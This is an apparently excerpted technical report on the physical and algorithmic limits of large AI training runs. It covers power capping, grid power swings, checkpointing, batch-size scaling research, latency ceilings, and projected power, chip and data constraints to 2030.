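Meta gets more work from its site by running chips below full power. It projected that a GB200 would lose 5% of its performance if limited to 1,000 watts, and 12% if limited to 900 watts. Chip energy per unit of work would fall by about 12% at 1,000 watts and about 15% at 900 watts. This is partly because chips waiting for memory or the network don't benefit from a higher power limit.

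With a fixed power supply, a limit of 1,000 watts per chip allowed enough extra chips to raise the site's total throughput by 9%. A 900-watt limit saved more energy per chip but raised throughput by only 6%, because every added chip needs its own share of processors, switches and cooling, and those don't use less power when the chip slows down. Konopik and colleagues treat this provisioning cost as fixed in their model.

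Meta planned for 960 watts per chip and raised the limit to 1,020 after measuring the finished site. It still couldn't use all the site's power, because different parts of the building hold different mixes of equipment, and in a job that spans the site, the part with the least spare power sets the limit for every chip. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this leaves 5 to 10% of the power unused.

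When power runs short, slowing every chip in a job slightly is better than slowing a few chips a lot, because the job runs at the speed of its slowest chip. Meta's control software therefore lowers the power limit for groups of racks together and avoids slowing the largest jobs where possible. This put some of the unused power to use and raised throughput by about 2%.

### Power swings

Chips that compute and wait in step can also cause problems for the electricity grid. A chip draws close to its maximum power while computing, but this can fall almost to idle when the whole cluster stops to combine gradients or save its state. The combined swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA.

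Fernandez and colleagues measured steady power rather than such deep drops because they averaged power over whole steps, and because their way of dividing the work spreads the exchanges over all the layers, so the chips rarely stop for long. Other ways of dividing the work leave one long exchange at the end of each step. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), communication takes well under half the time for ordinary models but can take more than half for mixture-of-experts models.

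*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 chips that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. The change between the two levels takes milliseconds. A fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts per minute, so it would need one to three minutes to match that change. NVIDIA says generators in general take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

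Repeated power swings can do more harm than a single one. Parts of the grid have natural frequencies, and a load that varies at one of these frequencies can build up large oscillations. Long transmission lines have natural frequencies below one cycle per second, while those of turbine shafts are seven or more. In the job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations across the eastern American grid with a swing of about 200 megawatts, which stopped only when operators disconnected the plant. A large training job could produce a swing of that size.

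One way to reduce swings in power use is to give the chips useless work while they wait. Microsoft's version runs extra matrix multiplications whenever activity drops, and it slows training by less than 5%. Meta's version runs all the time but gives way when training needs the chip. It can draw up to 800 watts per chip, slows training by less than 3%, and removed the power swings from a cluster that filled a whole site.

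The GB200 can also keep its power draw above a set minimum. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a minimum of 90% of the chip's rated power increased the job's total energy use by 10.5%. Even then, power could vary between 90 and 110% of the rated level. A 100-megawatt job could still swing by 20 megawatts, which would be too much for a grid operator that allowed only 10.

Batteries avoid most of this waste because they charge while the chips wait and discharge while the chips compute. In the *EasyRider* design, each rack has a battery for slow changes and a filter of capacitors and inductors for changes shorter than about 50 milliseconds. A sudden 80% drop in a rack's power reaches the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds. Jensen and colleagues tested a 10-kilowatt prototype, but modern AI racks draw more than 100. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack batteries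 with minimum power levels on the chips, because batteries large enough to handle the start and end of a job would be very expensive.

A site that runs several jobs can also start them a few seconds apart, so that one job computes while another communicates. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes choosing these delays automatically. The method needs no extra equipment and wastes almost no energy, but it can't help when a single job fills the site.

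### Failures and checkpoints

A failed chip usually stops the whole job, because the other chips need its part of the model. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters and optimiser state. After a failure, they replace the broken machine and restart from the last checkpoint, losing all the work done after it was saved.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training job, running on up to 16,384 H100s, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. That works out at one interruption per chip every 5.8 years. Hardware caused about 78% of the interruptions. Useful training still took up more than 90% of the time.

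At one failure per chip every five years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 26 minutes. How much time it would lose depends on the checkpoints. Suppose that each checkpoint stops training for a time δ, that the cluster trains for a time τ between checkpoints, and that failures are a time M apart on average. The checkpoints cost a share δ/τ of the time. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs a share τ/2M. The total loss is therefore about

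δ/τ + τ/2M.

Checkpointing more often increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest when τ = √(2δM), which gives a loss of √(2δ/M). John Young published this approximation in 1974. The table gives the results for 100,000 chips.

| Pause for each checkpoint | Best interval between checkpoints | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7.3 minutes | 28% |
| 10 seconds | 3.0 minutes | 11% |
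| 1 second | 56 seconds | 4% |

The approximation is slightly too high when failures are this frequent. For checkpoints that take a minute, an exact calculation with randomly timed failures gives 25%. Neither figure includes restart time. If finding the broken machine and restarting took five minutes, that would take another 19% of the time.

Shortening the pause is the most direct way to reduce the loss. The parameters and optimiser state of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model take up about 5.7 terabytes, or 0.35 gigabytes per chip when divided among 16,384 chips. A chip with a 50 GB/s link could in principle copy its share to another server's memory in seven milliseconds. Training can then continue while ordinary processors write the copy to permanent storage. The copy in memory is enough to recover from most failures, since usually only one server fails at a time.

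Keeping spare machines running and using software to find the broken machine automatically both shorten the restart. Developers can also test chips before a run and remove those that seem likely to fail.

With data parallelism, several copies of the model hold the same parameters, so a replacement machine can also recover them from a working copy instead of a checkpoint, although ZeRO removes some of this duplication. The other copies can also continue without the one that failed. If each copy uses 64 chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips holds about 1,560 copies, and losing one removes less than 0.1% of the cluster's capacity.

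Companies have had some success with such methods. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reports in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) that useful training took up 97% of a three-month run on 9,600 chips. If each chip failed once every five years and each checkpoint took a minute, that run would have lost about 9% of its time, even with instant restarts. But the loss could be higher than 3% on 100,000 chips, where failures would come about ten times as often.

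### Utilisation of large runs

Even when nothing has failed, chips in large runs do less than half of the arithmetic they could do at their peak rate. Meta reported 43% utilisation for Llama 3 on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384. Utilisation fell to 38% when the model trained on much longer texts. If useful training takes up 90% of the time, 41% utilisation means the chips do about 37% of the arithmetic they could have done over the whole run.

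DeepSeek's figures for V3 allow a similar estimate. The company used 2.66 million chip-hours to pre-train the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the H800's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic. But DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak rate, and utilisation measured against that rate was only about 17%.

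Low utilisation and supporting equipment together multiply the energy used in training. Meta's site can supply about 1,800 watts per GB200 chip, although the chip itself may draw only 1,020. If the site used its full supply and reached 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, each useful FLOP would take about 1.8 pJ. That is nearly four times the 0.48 pJ that a single chip would use at full power and its peak rate.

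## Why do larger batches stop saving time?

Updates must run in order, so extra chips can only speed up the work within each update. Tests by Fernandez and colleagues showed that extra chips soon help very little if the batch size is fixed. To keep more chips busy, a developer has to process more text per update. This shortens the run only if the model then needs fewer updates, and beyond a certain batch size, adding more text hardly reduces the number needed.

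### Averaging out the noise

Ideally, each update would use the true gradient, averaged over all the text the model could learn from. A batch gives only a noisy estimate, because different examples, such as a recipe and a page of computer code, give different gradients. Averaging B independent examples divides the variance of the estimate by B, so it divides the typical error by the square root of B.

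Suppose a parameter's true gradient is 1, and the gradients from single examples vary around it with a standard deviation of 1,000. Averaging 10,000 examples gives a typical error of 10, so the estimate has the wrong sign almost half the time. With a million examples, the error is 1 and the sign is right about 84% of the time. With 100 million, the error is 0.1 and the sign is practically always right. Another hundredfold increase would cut the error to 0.01, which would hardly change the update.

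McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much progress an update can make with a given amount of noise. For a single parameter, let G be the true gradient, σ² the variance between examples, and h the curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameter moves. If the program moves the parameter by ε times the estimated gradient, the expected change in the error is

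−εG² + ½ε²h(G² + σ²/B).

The first term is the gain from moving in the right direction. The second is the penalty for overshooting, which noise makes larger, so a noisy estimate calls for a smaller step. With the best choice of ε, the improvement is

largest possible improvement / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = σ²/G².

McCandlish and colleagues call B_noise the noise scale. In the case above, it is a million examples. A batch of that size gives half the largest possible improvement per update, a batch nine times as large gives 90%, and one 99 times as large gives 99%. Far below the noise scale, doubling the batch almost doubles the improvement per update.

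### The price of a shorter run

The same pattern holds over a whole run. To reach a given level of performance, the model needs

updates = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

data = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit).

S_min is the number of updates needed when batch size is unlimited, and E_min is the amount of data needed when batches are very small. The critical batch size, B_crit, equals E_min/S_min. Computation is proportional to the data processed.

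| Batch size (B_crit = 1) | Updates (minimum = 1) | Data and computation (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 100 |

Increasing the batch size from the critical size to nine times that makes training at most 1.8 times faster and takes five times the computation. The speedup is smaller if updates take longer on a larger cluster. At best, a run that takes 90 days on 10,000 chips would take 50 days on 90,000, and it would use five times the energy if each chip draws the same power. Conversely, reducing the batch to a ninth of the critical size saves 44% of the computation but requires five times as many updates.

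The first formula multiplies out to S_min + E_min/B. This has the same form as W/P + S, the upper limit on running time with P processors. Surplus processors sit idle in that case, whereas an oversized batch keeps every chip busy with text that adds almost nothing to the estimate. Utilisation doesn't reveal this waste, because it counts all the model's arithmetic as useful.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the formulas on eight tasks, from recognising handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2, and looked for the best step size at each batch size. Most runs fitted the predicted curve well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images, for a simple network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to over 10 million observations, for Dota 2 with five players a side. The Dota figure is a lower bound because the full set of runs would have needed too much computation. The noise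 scale, which takes much less computation to measure, predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten.

They also found that the critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more during a training run. As a model improves, the true gradient shrinks while the gradients from individual examples vary about as much as before, so σ²/G² rises. Larger language models had larger noise scales only because they reached a lower error. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), which announced the results, predicted that harder tasks would make ever larger batches useful, removing one potential limit on the growth of AI.

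### Two guesses about growth

How large a single training run can become depends heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had two conflicting estimates of this growth to choose from. One is based on information: the closer a model's predictions are to the real distribution of text, the more text it takes to detect the remaining error. The critical batch size should therefore be inversely proportional to the reducible error, the part that a better model could eliminate. If developers balance model size and data to make the best use of computation, this error is roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of computation, so the critical batch size should grow roughly as computation to the power 1/6.

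The other estimate came from DeepSeek, which reported an exponent of 0.33. With a thousand times the computation, the batch becomes 3.2 times as large under the first estimate and 9.8 times as large under the second. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used the more cautious figure, partly because DeepSeek had trained many of its models on more text than is usual for their size.

### Data matters more than model size

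In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues separated the effects of model size and data. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text and counted the updates each needed to reach a target error at different batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the point where a run needs 20% more data than it would with the best batch size. The McCandlish model allows the data to double, so on the same curve the 20% threshold can give a critical batch size only about a fifth as large.

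When data grew in proportion to model size, their fitted formula gave a critical batch size about 2.7 times as large for a model eight times as large. When the amount of data stayed fixed, the same increase in model size made it only 1.2 times as large. When they kept the model at 302 million parameters and varied the data, the critical batch size grew about as much as when both grew together. Making the model deeper instead of wider did not change the critical batch size, nor did using longer passages.

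Their theory offers a reason based on a simple regression problem, where the final error depends on the ratio of the learning rate (the step size) to the batch size. Doubling both therefore halves the number of updates without affecting the result, until the learning rate becomes so high that training is unstable. When noise is the main source of error, a longer run does best with a lower ratio, so the batch can grow larger before the learning rate reaches that limit. Sufficiently wide networks all learn in nearly the same way, so widening them further doesn't change which batch sizes are useful.

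*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives Zhang and colleagues' result for data as

critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47,

where D is the number of training tokens. That paper used the formula to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens, with a safety margin of 20%. With a hundred times the data, the critical batch size is 8.7 times as large, so a run at that size still needs 11.5 times as many updates. Gustafson's assumption that the serial part stays constant as the problem grows therefore fails for training.

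If model size and data grow in proportion, data grows as the square root of computation, and the formula implies that the critical batch size grows as computation to the power 0.235. This exponent is between the two estimates that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered. For 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 36 million tokens, but this is a long extrapolation from experiments that went up to roughly 25 billion training tokens.

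### Measurements during a run

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size at different stages of training in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They started from saved checkpoints of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained several copies of each checkpoint for another 2 billion tokens, each with a different batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose error stayed within 0.01 of the error with smaller batches.

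The critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 passages of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for both models, which supports Zhang and colleagues' finding that model size matters little. But the noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend. This is a serious problem for setting batch sizes from the noise scale. Merrill and colleagues point out that the usual shortcut for measuring it assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in every direction, neither of which is realistic for language models. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the noise scale as a useful intuition for where returns diminish, not as an exact estimator.

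If small batches are enough at first, a developer can start with them and increase the batch size later. Merrill and colleagues tried this on the 1-billion-parameter model, starting with 1,024 passages per batch and doubling the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. The table shows the results after pre-training on 608 billion tokens and a final stage of 50 billion, in which they gradually lowered the learning rate.

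| Batch size (passages) | Updates saved | Final training error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.5486 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5506 |

The growing batch saved 43% of the updates with no loss of quality by this measure. But the large fixed batch saved 75%, and its error was 0.002 higher than the small batch's, within the tolerance of 0.01 that Merrill and colleagues used to define the critical size. The schedule compares better on question-answering tasks, where the small batch did best, the growing batch second and the large batch worst.

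The levelling off is harder to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the critical batch size keeps growing with the amount of data. If the useful batch size stops rising partway through a run, its average over longer and longer runs should also approach a ceiling. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their measurements agree with that growth. One possible explanation is that their test was too short. At 17 million tokens per batch, 2 billion tokens allow only about 120 updates, which may not be enough for the model to recover from the change in batch size. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that a longer test could give higher figures.

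### The best batch and the largest useful batch

In experiments with AdamW, a widely used training method, the error for a fixed amount of data is lowest at an intermediate batch size, which grows with the amount of data. This contradicts the McCandlish model, in which smaller batches always use data more efficiently, so the best batch for a fixed amount of data is a single example. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) calls the intermediate size the optimal batch size, to distinguish it from the critical batch size. DeepSeek's exponent of 0.33 describes the optimal batch size, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph were comparing estimates of two different quantities.

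Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a formula that covers both. For a model with N parameters, a batch of M tokens and K updates, the error is

E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ,

where the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. With a fixed amount of data, a larger batch reduces the third term but increases the fourth, because it leaves fewer updates. The best batch size balances the two. Fitted to 246 combinations of model size, batch size and number of updates, the formula makes it grow as the amount of data to the power 0.566, whatever the model's size. It also reproduces Zhang and colleagues' finding that the value of larger batches depends mainly on data.

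Other published exponents for the optimal batch size range from 0.383 to 0.688, so with a hundred times the data, the best batch would be between 6 and 24 times as large. Schaipp estimates that developers can choose any batch size within about a fourfold range and waste no more than 5% of the computation.

Fitting the formula to its main dataset gives an E of about zero, which would mean that a large enough model with enough data could predict text perfectly. Schaipp acknowledges that this can't be right and that the formula is unreliable for choosing model size.

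### Optimisers that can use larger batches

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. Adam and its variant AdamW adjust the step for each parameter separately, while newer optimisers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo use the relationships between parameters in a weight matrix. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, compared five optimisers for training a language model on 1.7 billion tokens, tuning each one at every batch size. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch. At 2 million, Shampoo was best and SOAP came third.

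Dang and colleagues explain the reversal with a simplified model of training. An optimiser that corrects for curvature takes larger steps in directions where the error changes slowly. These steps speed up learning but also amplify noise, so the optimiser can do worse than a simpler method when batches are small and better when they are large. They prove that this can happen even when both methods use their best possible settings.

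Part of the penalty for large batches may come from using the wrong settings. Dang and colleagues tried 216 rules for adjusting Muon's settings in language-model training, and more for image recognition, and no single rule was best for both. In language-model training, two rules derived from theory did worse than no adjustment once batches reached a million tokens. Merrill and colleagues increased the learning rate with the square root of the batch size in their measurements. If that rule is wrong for very large batches, their method would underestimate the critical batch size.

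Another experiment by Dang and colleagues suggests that the penalty is concentrated in very few directions. Partway through training, they raised the batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens but kept small-batch updates in the 768 directions, out of about 85 million, with the sharpest curvature. This removed 35 to 59.5% of the extra error over the next 8% of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. Treating the sharpest directions differently might make larger batches more useful, though the experiment covered only the period just after the switch, not the end of training.

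Evidence from larger models also favours the newer optimisers. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models, one with 3 billion active parameters out of 30 billion and the other with 8 billion out of 72 billion. At the ordinary batch size, Muon did as well as AdamW or better. Larger batches further improved the models trained with Muon but not those trained with AdamW. Some of the paper's pre-training schedules raised the batch to 50 and 75 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' formula, which comes from models trained with Adam, gives about 17 million for the 3 trillion tokens used to train the smaller model.

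Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought optimisers that make full use of curvature could greatly increase the critical batch size, but doubted they would ever be practical for the largest runs. Muon and SOAP achieve some of the benefit with manageable overhead. But a larger critical batch size only raises the number of chips beyond which adding more saves little time.

Sparse models, such as mixtures of experts, may also be able to use larger batches, because each expert's gradient averages over only the tokens sent to it. In DeepSeek's V3, which uses 8 of 256 experts per token, a batch of 16 million tokens gives each expert about half a million on average. Sparse models therefore plausibly need larger batches to get equally good gradient estimates, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered the question open in 2024. The Muon results show that large batches can work for sparse models, but testing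 whether sparsity is the reason would take a comparison with dense models trained in the same way.

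## How large can one training run become?

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. Training computation for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If this growth continues, the largest run will reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027 and 2 × 10³¹ in early 2032.

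Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated in 2024 that a three-month run on H100 chips starts to lose utilisation at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a run could not finish in three months however many chips it used. Developers can train for longer, but better chips and methods soon make the model obsolete, and Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months. Electric power, chips, data and money also limit the size of a run, and developers will probably reach some of these limits first.

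### The latency ceiling

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat each layer of a model as two matrix multiplications. The backward pass adds only two more per layer to the sequence, because the gradients of the weights can be computed later. Updating a model with L layers therefore takes at least 4L matrix multiplications in sequence.

Adding chips makes each chip's share of a multiplication smaller, but starting the work and passing on the result still take some minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for the multiplication alone on an A100. They estimate that the network adds about the same, for a total of about nine microseconds. With 100 layers and four successive multiplications per layer, an update takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.

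Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion such updates. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model can process 8.8 quadrillion (8.8 × 10¹⁵) tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a run makes the best use of its computation with about 20 tokens per parameter. That gives a model with 440 trillion parameters, and the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives

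6 × (4.4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

In symbols, the largest possible run is

0.3 × (B × T / 4Lt)²,

where B is the batch size in tokens, T the length of the run, L the number of layers and t the delay per multiplication. The bracket is the number of tokens that the model can process in the time. Halving the delay doubles that number, which suits a model twice as large, so the ceiling quadruples. Doubling the batch size or the length of the run has the same effect. A nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month one.

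This delay hardly matters today. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when Falcon-180B, a 2023 language model, was trained, each chip's share of a multiplication took about a millisecond, over a hundred times the minimum.

### Why utilisation falls earlier

A run at the latency ceiling would waste most of its chips' time, because each layer would wait for the previous one. A pipeline can keep all the layers busy, but it needs about two microbatches per layer. Each microbatch takes six multiplications per layer, two forward and four backward, so an update takes at least 12Lt instead of 4Lt. With updates three times as long, the largest run is a ninth of the size, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

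That figure still assumes that chips can work efficiently on pieces that take only nine microseconds. Limited bandwidth prevents this, because cutting a multiplication into smaller pieces reduces the arithmetic in each piece faster than it reduces the data the piece has to exchange. A server with eight H100s, each with a 50 GB/s link to other servers, has to wait for the network unless its piece of a weight matrix has at least 26,400 rows and columns. It also has to wait for its own memory if it processes fewer than 591 tokens at a time.

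A piece of that size takes the server about 104 microseconds at its peak rate. Replacing nine microseconds with 104 reduces the largest efficient run by a factor of about 130, to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The model would have about 13 trillion parameters. Training it in three months at 40% utilisation would take about 6.3 million H100s.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also wrote a fuller simulation that searches for the fastest way to divide the work. They set the limit at the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. On H100s, the limit was 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for ordinary models and 7 × 10²⁸ for mixtures of experts. On the older A100s, it was 3 × 10²⁸ for ordinary models. The H100's limit is lower because its arithmetic rate improved more than the speed of its links. In the simpler formula, doubling the arithmetic rate alone lowers the limit 16-fold, and doubling the network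 bandwidth alone raises it 16-fold.

A developer can exceed this limit by paying for more chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation then typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips would therefore do about five times as much work. At the latency ceiling, extra chips would not increase the amount of work done.

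### What would raise the limits

The table gives the point where utilisation starts to fall for ordinary models on H100s under different assumptions. The figure for Zhang and colleagues' batch-size formula comes from Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, and the rest are from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

| Change | Utilisation starts to fall at (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
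| A tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed and a tenth of the latency | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and a tenth of the latency | 9 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size grows as Zhang and colleagues found | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Batch size grows with DeepSeek's exponent of 0.33 | 3 × 10³³ |

Improving bandwidth and latency together helps far more than improving either alone, because the other soon becomes the bottleneck. A tenfold cut in latency also raises the ceiling a hundredfold, to about 2 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think this may be the largest cut possible without a fundamentally new technology, since the remaining delay would be only a few times as long as a chip takes to read its own memory. Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware.

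Batch size has such a large effect because a larger run can use a larger batch, which in turn makes an even larger run possible. In the cautious case, the batch grows only about as fast as the number of layers, so the two effects roughly cancel. Both batch-size figures are uncertain, because DeepSeek's exponent is for the optimal batch size, not the critical one, and Zhang and colleagues derived their formula from much smaller models.

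Making models shallower would also raise the ceiling, and halving the number of layers would quadruple it. In some experiments, researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of quality. It is much less clear whether a model could learn equally well with fewer layers from the start.

### The assumptions and the models of 2026

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that no chip fails. If each chip failed once every five years, a cluster of 6.3 million would have a failure every 25 seconds. Even with one-second checkpoints and instant restarts, stopping the whole cluster each time would waste about a quarter of the run. To avoid this, the healthy copies of the model would have to continue without the broken one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the problem difficult but probably manageable.

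They also assume that every expert gets equal work and that most communication happens during arithmetic, and they leave out part of the attention computation. These simplifications all make the limits look higher than they would be in practice.

Recent models depart from the assumed 20 tokens per parameter. Reflection AI's Beam trained on about 1,000 tokens for every active parameter. The latency ceiling fixes the number of tokens a run can process, so a higher ratio means a smaller model, which does less arithmetic on each token. With Beam's ratio, the ceiling would be about 50 times lower, at 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

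But batches are already much larger than 4 million tokens. Epoch AI cites speculation that GPT-4 used 60 million, and some 2026 experiments with the Muon optimiser used up to 75 million. A batch of 60 million tokens raises the ceiling 225-fold, which more than makes up for Beam's ratio if the number of layers stays at 100. The number of layers would probably rise, however. The trend that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer from DeepMind's models gives about 800 layers for a model with 440 trillion parameters, which would lower the ceiling 64-fold.

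In August 2024, Epoch AI used quite different inputs to estimate a ceiling of between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. It assumed a nine-month run, batches of 60 million tokens and a delay of at least 110 microseconds per layer, which could rise to 400 microseconds if the exchanges also had to pass between servers through a standard tree network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figure lies within this range, and they say it could be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred.

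The figure of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the fall in utilisation is more out of date, because it assumes eight-chip servers. If each chip in NVIDIA's newer 72-chip racks does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and has a 100 GB/s link to other racks, the smallest piece of work that bandwidth allows to run efficiently takes about 7.7 microseconds, compared with 104 for the old server. The nine-microsecond delay is then a tighter limit than bandwidth, and the formula gives 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP for the fall.

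That is probably too high, because the formula gives the same result for H100s with NVLink speed between all chips, where the fuller simulation gave only 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Even so, clusters of such racks could probably exceed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by a factor of about ten before utilisation fell much.

### Electric power

If a cluster does 10¹² useful FLOP per joule, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP takes 2 × 10¹⁶ joules. Over three months, that is an average of about 2.5 gigawatts (GW). Most evidence from real clusters suggests the run would need more power.

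Meta trained Llama 3.1 with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 72 days, and Epoch AI estimates the installed power capacity at 27 megawatts. That gives 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. The newer Meta site with GB200 chips would reach about 5.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Both figures use power capacity rather than metered consumption, so they somewhat understate efficiency.

| Efficiency | FLOP per joule | Power for 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months | In nine months |
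|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (H100) | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 11 GW | 3.5 GW |
| Meta's GB200 site at 40% utilisation | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 4.6 GW | 1.5 GW |
| Assumed | 10¹² | 2.5 GW | 0.8 GW |

The GB200 site could reach 10¹² FLOP per joule by using 8-bit arithmetic at 36% utilisation. DeepSeek's utilisation by that measure was only about 17% when it trained V3.

The largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest known is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could do about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, nine times as much as Grok 4 required, or 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months.

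Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, the record would reach 6.3 million H100s in early 2028. Hyperion, the largest planned data centre on Epoch AI's list, would fall short of that, although companies may still announce larger sites. The record for power capacity has doubled more slowly, every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

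Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expect the largest training runs to draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems was doubling every nine months. It projects that the leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. That is as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce, and no existing industrial site uses nearly as much. In 2024, Epoch AI judged that 2 to 5 GW was feasible for one American site by 2030 and that more than 10 GW was unlikely, so the largest runs may have to use several sites.

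### Chips and data

In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimated how large a run each resource would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, with power as the first limit and chip production as the second. The analysis left out the fall in utilisation. On clusters of eight-chip H100 servers, this fall would come at a tenth of that size, before either of the other limits. With the newer racks, power would probably be the first limit.

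Power may be easier to expand than chip production. Epoch AI estimated that companies could add large amounts of gas or solar power within three to five years, and that by 2030 the equipment to power a run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Chip production depends on a few specialised steps, such as advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory manufacturing. AI chips already used most of the capacity for these steps in 2024.

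Even so, Epoch AI thought that a single run in 2030 could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of only about 20 million by the end of 2025. The capacity they sell each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

Data is the most uncertain limit. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 260 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion would be available by 2030, counting images, video and repeated use of the same text. At Beam's ratio of tokens to active parameters, the same run would need about 1.8 quadrillion tokens. A developer of very sparse models could therefore run out of data well before it reached the latency ceiling. Epoch AI's estimate excludes training data generated by models, because the evidence on it was mixed.

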